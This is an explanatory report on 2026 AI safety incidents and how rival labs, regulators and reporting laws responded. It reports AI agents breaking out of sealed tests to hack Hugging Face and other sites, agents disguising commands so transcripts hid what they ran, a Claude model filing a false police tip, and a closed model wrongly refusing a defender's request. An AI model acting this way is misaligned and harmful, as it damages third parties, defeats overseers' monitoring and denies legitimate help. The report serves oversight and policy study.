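Some discoveries came from outside the labs and their vendors. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. It told the Canadian government on September 28. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said they resembled activity it had traced to the company, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The government said there was no sign that its systems had been compromised.

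OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said it had found no sign that they had compromised any of the sites. On the same day, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

On July 28, OpenAI had written that its review had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face breach. That statement is consistent with the failed attempts on government websites, because it did not rule out less serious activity. Other labs trying to learn which behavior to look for would have wanted to know about the failed attempts too, especially since they came weeks before the successful attack.

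Anthropic's report of October 9 had a similar lesson. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to police. In another case, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

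Anthropic disclosed the false tip 12 weeks after it happened and a month after describing its search of 481 million transcripts. That search had ruled out other incidents as severe as the four break-ins, but not less severe unwanted actions. A lab's statement that it found nothing similar is hard to interpret unless the lab explains what it counted as similar.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to compare with Anthropic's four confirmed break-ins because large searches can flag many harmless cases, as the first scan in Anthropic's September search did.

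### Did the labs warn each other privately?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement to warn each other about these incidents. Anthropic did not mention the Forum in its July 30 post, nor did OpenAI in its August summary.

The labs may still have shared information through the Forum, which rarely describes particular exchanges, and their staff may have talked informally. But the known warnings came through other channels. Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, and Irregular said that it had notified the other affected labs itself.

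A private warning might have been most valuable before the breach. By July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken control of an internal service, but OpenAI is known to have told only JFrog. The fault in Irregular's tests had already led to break-ins, including Anthropic's in January and Google's in May, but neither lab knew about them. A message to Forum members that week could have prompted Anthropic to search its records more than two weeks earlier.

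## July to December 2026: what labs and their competitors said in public about each other's failures

Competitors publicly reacted to the Hugging Face breach mostly by arguing about policy. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, employees of rival labs had jointly asked for a way to slow AI development, and a group of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had used the breach to promote *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Each group published a letter, and OpenAI backed both. In November a large coalition attacked Anthropic, not OpenAI, by name.

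### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

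*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied that day's list of signers, which had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who had asked OpenAI for a transcript of the attack, also signed.

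The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger Scott Alexander looked for other endorsements when the letter came out, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that he had seen none from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or their companies' Twitter accounts. Senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta had therefore signed without visible support from their employers.

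The signers wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

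Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication Transformer, thinks American labs may be in an easier position, where each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. Whether a lab is in that position depends on how much it fears the results of racing. The invented payoffs below are for one lab with one rival. The last column subtracts 3 for the danger whenever at least one lab races.

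| The lab | Its rival | Lab's payoff, ignoring the danger | Lab's payoff, counting the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 8 | 8 |
| Races | Slows | 10 | 7 |
| Slows | Races | 3 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 2 |

A lab that ignores the danger always does better by racing. Its payoff is 10 instead of 8 if its rival slows down, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival races. A lab that takes the danger into account should still race if its rival races, but should slow down if its rival does. If the labs take the danger into account, a public letter can help by showing each lab that many people at the others would also prefer to slow down. If they ignore the danger, a letter changes nothing, and somebody has to enforce an agreement to slow down.

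Hashim adds that competition between the United States and China is a harder problem. Nobody knows whether Chinese developers see the same danger, and each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Whose interests the letter served

The letter suggests that the labs saw a shared risk, because its signers worked for direct competitors yet described a problem common to all of them. On June 4, weeks before the breach, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, so it did not adopt this position to exploit OpenAI's failure.

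But a slowdown across all companies would also suit the leaders, because challengers would find it harder to catch up. OpenAI had a further reason to endorse the letter, since public discussion of an industry-wide race drew attention away from its own failed controls. Union Carbide's chairman had similarly called Bhopal an industry issue.

On July 29, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Alexander had already discussed a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and had let safety groups act as figureheads, so that it would look more grassroots and less like a breach of competition law. He gave the theory about a 30% chance of being true. Altman's remark makes part of it more plausible, though a company can help with a letter's wording without organizing it. Alexander credited the letter to two outside groups, Guidelight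 AI Standards and Encode AI.

A company can favor a policy both because it is safer and because it is profitable, so the letter alone is weak evidence of motive. Anything a lab gave up without waiting for its competitors is better evidence.

### OpenAI pauses its training

Altman said in late July that OpenAI had paused training after the breach. Alexander noted that Altman had not made clear whether the pause covered one model or all of them. Alexander still thought the pause counted against the popular theory that OpenAI was exaggerating the incident to advertise its models, since a pause delays new products and reduces profits. He said he would change his mind if OpenAI turned out to have needed to rearrange its chips anyway.

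OpenAI gave more detail on August 18. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training exercises continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources toward safety.

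The breach was only one reason for the August measures. Tests had suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July, Platformer had asked in *A big week for AI denialism* whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level, and OpenAI did not respond. OpenAI's own rules may therefore have already required the August measures.

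On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites, and a few hours later it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Condon called this the second halt in three months, apparently counting the July and August measures as one.

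These pauses put OpenAI at more of a disadvantage than signing a letter, because competitors could keep training during them. However, outsiders largely had to rely on OpenAI's account of what had stopped and when it restarted. They could not easily distinguish a pause prompted by the breach from one OpenAI would have needed anyway for ordinary repairs.

### Amodei's call in September

On September 12, Amodei proposed a way to make such promises easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that two things had convinced him that labs must improve their models more slowly: the Hugging Face breach, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

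Amodei rejected the idea that the breach was one company's failure. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier lab should act as if the breach "had happened to them". This directly states the shared-risk view, and he wrote it three days after Anthropic admitted that its own models' behavior was misaligned.

His plan had three steps:

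- Each lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it was legally difficult for competitors to arrange by themselves.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

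Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act on their own well enough to be useful for studying these dangers. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models in an extra year or two.

The essay was also good for Anthropic's reputation. Amodei wrote that the company wanted labs to compete on safety, and he asked governments to require other labs to match its first step. He also wrote that pacing need not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic would have gained if customers saw it as the lab that moved first, though this does not make the proposal insincere. Anthropic also did not commit to a pause like OpenAI's, since Amodei stated that pacing did not mean halting training.

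Competitors reacted warmly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed Astra's launch the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had also urged the labs to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But the labs' plan depended on the federal government, and in late September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said the country was far ahead of China and would stay there.

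### The campaign for open-weight models

Nvidia and its allies, already worried about new restrictions, drew a different lesson from the breach. On July 20, Axios had reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on top Chinese AI models, many of which are open-weight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also raised the possibility of sanctions over claims that Chinese developers were training their models on the outputs of American ones.

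On July 24, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it over the weekend. On July 27, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 members, including Hugging Face, that would develop open tools for defending against cyberattacks.

The alliance's best argument came from Hugging Face's investigation. When the company asked a leading closed model for help, the model refused, apparently because its safeguards misclassified a defensive request as an attempted attack. Hugging Face then got help from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

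*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models generally refused such requests, partly because the White House feared they would help foreign attackers. Nvidia argued that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines are held back when speed matters most.

The argument is serious because a company under attack cannot wait for a vendor to review its request and may not want to send details of its weaknesses to an outside company. Running an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both problems. The refusal was also a safety measure working badly, so the makers of closed models had something to fix in their own products.

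### Did an open model defend Hugging Face?

Some supporters went much further. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, reposted commentary that described the Chinese model's "heroic stand" and called the episode proof that open models can win battles.

Alexander argued that this got the order of events wrong. OpenAI's models broke in, took what they were looking for and left before Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to study the records of the attack. GLM-5.2 explained some technical details but did not identify the attacker. The public learned who was responsible only when OpenAI recognized its own agents and came forward.

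Perrigo's account differs slightly, because Hugging Face told him that it could detect the intrusion only with the open-weight model's help. Even if that is right, Hugging Face detected the break-in too late to prevent it. The episode therefore supports the narrower claim that an open-weight model can help a victim understand an attack when closed models refuse. That matters because a company that doesn't know what an intruder did cannot be sure it has closed every way back in.

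It is also weak evidence against restricting the most powerful open-weight models. Perrigo reports that many people put them three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack. Once a developer releases a model, users can strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy. The open letter acknowledged that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The maker of a closed model can at least suspend an attacker's account, and could help victims by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, if the government allowed it.

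The campaigners had commercial reasons to prefer the more dramatic story. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when more people use them. Delangue also asked OpenAI for full transparency and $100 million to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defenses. Platformer called the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, though its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because the company sells closed models and, as Platformer notes, had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open-weight ones. Alexander suggests that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid trouble, and that a story in which AI helped the victim was less damaging than one in which nobody stopped the attack.

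### Anthropic stands apart

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the open-weight letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On July 27, Amodei published a separate statement saying that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called less capable ones "a public good" but wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. He argued that people should test whether open models were more dangerous instead of assuming the answer.

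Musk replied to Nvidia's letter with "Jensen is right", referring to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg also defended open source. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called Anthropic's statement hypocritical because the company had trained its models on other people's work without permission but objected when competitors trained on Claude's outputs.

OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but within a week much of the argument was about Anthropic, which had no part in that breach and had not yet disclosed its own. Anthropic drew criticism for taking a different position from everyone else, whereas in ordinary spillover a company is criticized because it resembles the one at fault.

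### What rivals said about each other's incidents

Rival executives' best-known statements about the Hugging Face breach were mild. After the breach, Musk publicly agreed with Huang in July and with Amodei in September, whereas in December 2025 he had mocked Waymo within a day of its cars' failure in San Francisco. Amodei called OpenAI's agents a "fanatically devoted collective", but he was arguing that every lab should worry.

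Altman did not blame competitors either. In November he described the rivalry between labs as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. By then OpenAI and its largest competitors had all disclosed or confirmed break-ins, so any lab that attacked another over such a failure risked criticism for its own.

Anthropic came closest to using OpenAI's failure as a way to set itself apart in its July 30 disclosure, which listed how its own incidents differed. It made a broader claim in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, accused it of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development.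 Those measures may be good, but they do not show that other labs' safeguards are weaker.

Commentators outside the labs were quicker to rank them. Alexander quotes the writer Fiora Starlight, who argued that OpenAI gave too little attention to its models' values in training, and that this probably helped explain why Anthropic had not had a comparable public failure. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations. The companies' training methods may still differ as she described, but the lack of known incidents at Anthropic was poor evidence of that, because the company had not yet searched its records.

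Beth Barnes of METR, by contrast, praised two of OpenAI's choices. The company had tested its models' dangerous abilities with fewer safeguards, which carries a risk for the lab but gives everyone more information about what the models can do. It had also kept its policy of not training models against chain-of-thought monitors. If competitors punish a lab for an incident during a useful test, other labs have a reason to stop running such tests.

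Like company executives, salespeople can use a rival's failure. They can mention it privately to customers, and those conversations leave no public record.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The nonprofit chose the timing deliberately. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the statement as coming ahead of the stock offering.

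Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges from the nonprofit's announcement:

- Anthropic warned about AI systems that improve themselves, but presented that work to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Amodei's essay gives the first charge some support. He wrote that self-improvement had started at Anthropic and that labs should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second charge weakens the spokesperson's defense in September, which relied on the same policy. The third is harder to reconcile with Axios' account that no lab had pushed more for regulation than Anthropic. Both could be true if Anthropic supported some bills and tried to soften others.

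The statement also calls the regulation Anthropic wanted "self-serving". In 2025, Sacks had similarly accused the company of using fear to win rules that favored it, 404 Media reported.

The statement does not mention Claude's break-ins. Its introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals were also racing to build superintelligence, but the statement singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company and using that reputation for commercial and political gain. In the worked example, a company that boasts about safety loses more when it has an incident. The statement suggests that boasting can also make a company a target at other times, because critics hold it to what it said.

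More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to the organizer's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). They included safety researchers who wanted AI development to stop and "accelerationists" who wanted it to go faster. Of the roughly 90 signers displayed on the statement's website, none listed OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI as a current employer, but a few had commercial ties to competitors or to open-weight AI.

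| Critic of Anthropic in 2026 | Position | Tie to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser | None as an official |
| Jacob Coxon | Former Anthropic researcher | None known |
| Dan Hendrycks | Head of the Center for AI Safety | Advised xAI on safety in 2025 |
| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder of Hugging Face | His company hosts open-weight models that compete with Claude |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief executive of River AI | Co-founded xAI |
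| Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl, Peter Scholze | University researchers | None known |

Hendrycks's role is notable because he had defended xAI when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticized it in 2025. But rivalry cannot explain most of the signatures, and the merits of the charges do not depend on who made them.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. At the stock exchange the next day, Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) also quotes his promise to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. He was responding to wider doubts about whether a listed company would put safety before profit. His promise resembled the commitment that critics accused Anthropic of dropping in February, but he did not say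 what would trigger a pause.

### Did anyone gain?

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI, and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the stock offering and another $26 billion privately.

The valuations don't establish that Anthropic profited from OpenAI's failure, because much else happened between May and November. Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI before the breach. Its models led most independent benchmarks in July, and business customers kept paying premium prices for them. Anthropic also had bad news, including the break-ins it disclosed and an export-control order that had taken its best models offline for nearly three weeks. The valuations do show that disclosing several incidents did not stop a lab from raising a record sum.

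The November statement probably had little chance to affect the offering. Companies usually set the price of new shares shortly before trading begins, so investors had only hours to react.

The consequences for OpenAI are clearer. It paused training, delayed Astra and kept its largest planned training run on hold, and California sued it over the Hugging Face incident. Altman said in September that the company had also delayed its plans to go public, but the breach may not have been the reason. None of this shows how many customers OpenAI lost or whether they went to its competitors.

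Anthropic's reputation for safety brought it problems as well as customers. In its offering documents, Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

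The share-price comparisons that economists made for airlines and chemical companies don't work well here, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately owned in July. Google's parent company and Meta were listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a change in demand for their AI models would barely move their share prices. Researchers would need records of which businesses changed suppliers after each disclosure, like the insurance claims that showed what Vioxx patients switched to. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so their price after the next incident at OpenAI will at least show whether investors expect Anthropic to gain or lose.

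## Reporting laws and sharing proposals, 2025 to 2026: would rivals learn from the next incident?

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already required AI companies to report some safety incidents. A similar law in New York takes effect on January 1, 2027. In all three places, companies report to a government office, and nobody has to tell other labs what was learned.

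### What each law requires

California's law, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's trained parameters, and death or bodily injury results.
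- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

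Only the deception category covers near misses. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers revised the bill to limit some categories to incidents that cause harm, drop a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

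The EU's AI Act instead requires reports of "serious incidents" involving general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for reporting. But the criteria remain partly unspecified, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* points out.

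| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
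| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information |

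California's 15-day deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. Under the New York text published by the State Senate, the deadline runs from when a company either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

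The reports can be very short. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. A competitor's engineers could fix little with that information even if they received it.

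Rival labs are unlikely to receive the incident reports that California collects. The state may forward them to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but competitors are not on the list. CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, reports that even legislators may get versions with trade secrets removed.

California's emergency office must also send the legislature and governor an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027, and later ones every year. If the office reviews an incident just after sending the first summary, a year could pass before the incident appears in the next one. Officials may have to leave out technical details to avoid revealing whose model failed, because so few companies train frontier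 models.

New York could do more without passing another law. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, the state's new AI office may consider additional requirements, including ones on information after an incident and on "sharing plans and protocols". The office could use this power to require labs to plan how they would warn each other.

### The Hugging Face breach

The table below applies each law to the Hugging Face breach and to the April break-in, the earliest of those Anthropic disclosed in July. New York's law was not yet in force, so its row is hypothetical.

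| Law | Hugging Face breach: report due? | Anthropic's April break-in: report due? | Would competitors have received the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to state officials, though this is arguable | Probably not | No |
| RAISE Act | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Possibly | No |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that OpenAI's breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

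Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were less certain. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills and had not designed the test to make them deceive anyone. But it was not yet clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

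On August 26, 16 days after Snow spoke, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring. The remaining question is whether the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach fits both descriptions. But the damage was far below the law's threshold, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that the breach was too remote from a disaster on that scale. The case for reporting was therefore stronger after August 26 than when Snow rejected it, but still uncertain.

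Arnold and Llerena object to making companies resolve such questions before a report is due. It often takes an investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, so a law that requires a report only once the answer is known defeats much of its purpose.

The EU's rules worked better. OpenAI notified the European AI Office of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

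One reason for doubt is an exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test. Only one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. If every model in a future incident were still in testing, a lab would have a stronger argument for staying silent.

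Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, but OpenAI's competitors didn't learn that OpenAI's models had caused it until OpenAI said so on July 21. If California's law had applied, OpenAI could have waited until about August 4 and then told only the state. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so a confidential report alone might not have prompted that review.

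### Anthropic's April break-in

Nobody at Anthropic knew about the April break-in until July 24. The legal reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so none had started during those three months. A lab can follow these rules and still miss an incident in its own records.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the break-in once the company found it. No injury was known, and it is hard to say the model deceived its developer when it used an open internet connection in a test that told it to hack. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The law's computing threshold could also exempt the incident, because California only encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models.

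Anthropic might have had to report the breach to the European AI Office if the model was already on the market and the breach was serious enough. The code's five-day limit would have given it until July 29, and it published its account on July 30. Regulators would have received the report about a day before the public account came out, but competitors would not necessarily have seen the report.

OpenAI has proposed a partial fix. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law would then cover behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

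That wording would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably Anthropic's April break-in. The word "could" might extend it to some near misses. But it would leave out failures that stay inside a lab's own network, such as the one on July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. That failure was a better warning than anything that came after the attack, because there was still time to act on it.

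In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still described getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's unfinished tasks.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

On September 18, the research organization GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Kara argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that labs report incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The brief makes seven recommendations.

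Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these two changes would have covered OpenAI's July 5 discovery. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

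Even the faster report would have helped only if an official had understood it and called OpenAI or its competitors within three days. The Frontier Model Forum also reasonably warns that authorities could receive too many reports. Anthropic's first scan in its September search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and regulators could do little with that many.

An objective definition of a reportable incident would help, like the one the NTSB recommended for close encounters between aircraft. A lab might have to report whenever a model reaches a network its test was meant to block, or gains administrator-level control of a system without permission. Staff could apply this rule without deciding what the model intended.

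Arnold and Llerena also suggest limiting the burden by letting a lab send a brief notice while it contains the problem and a full account afterward, and by letting it combine less urgent incidents into a periodic report. They warn against tying the duty to report to a risk assessment that the company can choose to skip, because that would give the company a reason to skip it.

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research showed why inviting investigators voluntarily is not enough. The company set the dates and excluded its own response from the inquiry. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' work but told Mission Local that it included almost nothing about "OpenAI's organizational failures". Managers at other labs may learn the most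 from those failures.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would also have covered the Hugging Face breach. But an annual audit differs from an investigation that starts within days of an incident, so the veto explains only part of the gap.

Investigators also need to know whose agent caused the damage and what it did. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, and rules on what data labs must preserve. Competitors can't ask the responsible lab for details if nobody knows which lab it was. Hugging Face, for example, did not know who had attacked it when it announced the breach. Mission Local cites a Reuters report from September that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German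 website.

Anthropic could find its April break-in because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 60 days, the July review would probably have missed it. Transcripts alone may not be enough, because OpenAI's agents had learned to disguise commands in theirs. A good preservation rule would also cover network and system logs, which record what the machines did.

The brief recommends pilot safe-harbor programs to encourage candid, early reports. The main objection, discussed below with the risk of lawsuits, is that these programs could protect negligence.

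**Fixes and shared lessons.** Finally, GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix a failure, regulators to check that they did, and someone to make sure the lesson reaches the whole industry. No current law in California, New York or the EU clearly requires lessons to be shared this way. Without that sharing, a regulator could receive excellent reports from four labs about the same faulty test environment while a fifth lab kept using it.

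### Who could pass the lesson on?

A government agency could itself summarize a lab's incident report without naming the lab, check the summary with the lab for accuracy and send it to every developer. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies. Agencies would need engineers who could tell an important report from a trivial one, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have enough expertise for the most serious national security cases.

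Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Each state would then not have to discover the same pattern by itself. Labs in those states would still learn nothing unless a regulator contacted them.

#### A sharing center for AI

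In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and banking. Other industries already have such centers.

Such a center could reach many more companies than the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers only its members. But the same ambiguity arises when the threat is a lab's own model. A bank needs to know how to block a rogue agent, while a competing lab also needs to know what in the training or test setup led the agent to attack. A center designed around outside attackers might collect only what the bank needs.

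Specialists still regard this kind of sharing as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations. It ranks better sharing of incidents and threat information second in importance among security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and two other contributors work for Irregular, the vendor whose faulty test environments affected several labs, and the paper acknowledges that Irregular could profit from some of its recommendations.

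#### Insurance data

Insurers have their own reasons to collect incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of such reports. An insurer that covered several labs could notice the same fault at two of them and require the rest to fix it as a condition of coverage. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer used INPO's ratings in a similar way.

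A data pool run by insurers would be less useful if the largest labs chose to cover their own losses. Labs would also report fewer near misses if each report raised their premiums. Insurers could reduce that problem by basing premiums on whether a lab fixed its faults, not just on how many it reported.

#### Sharing across borders

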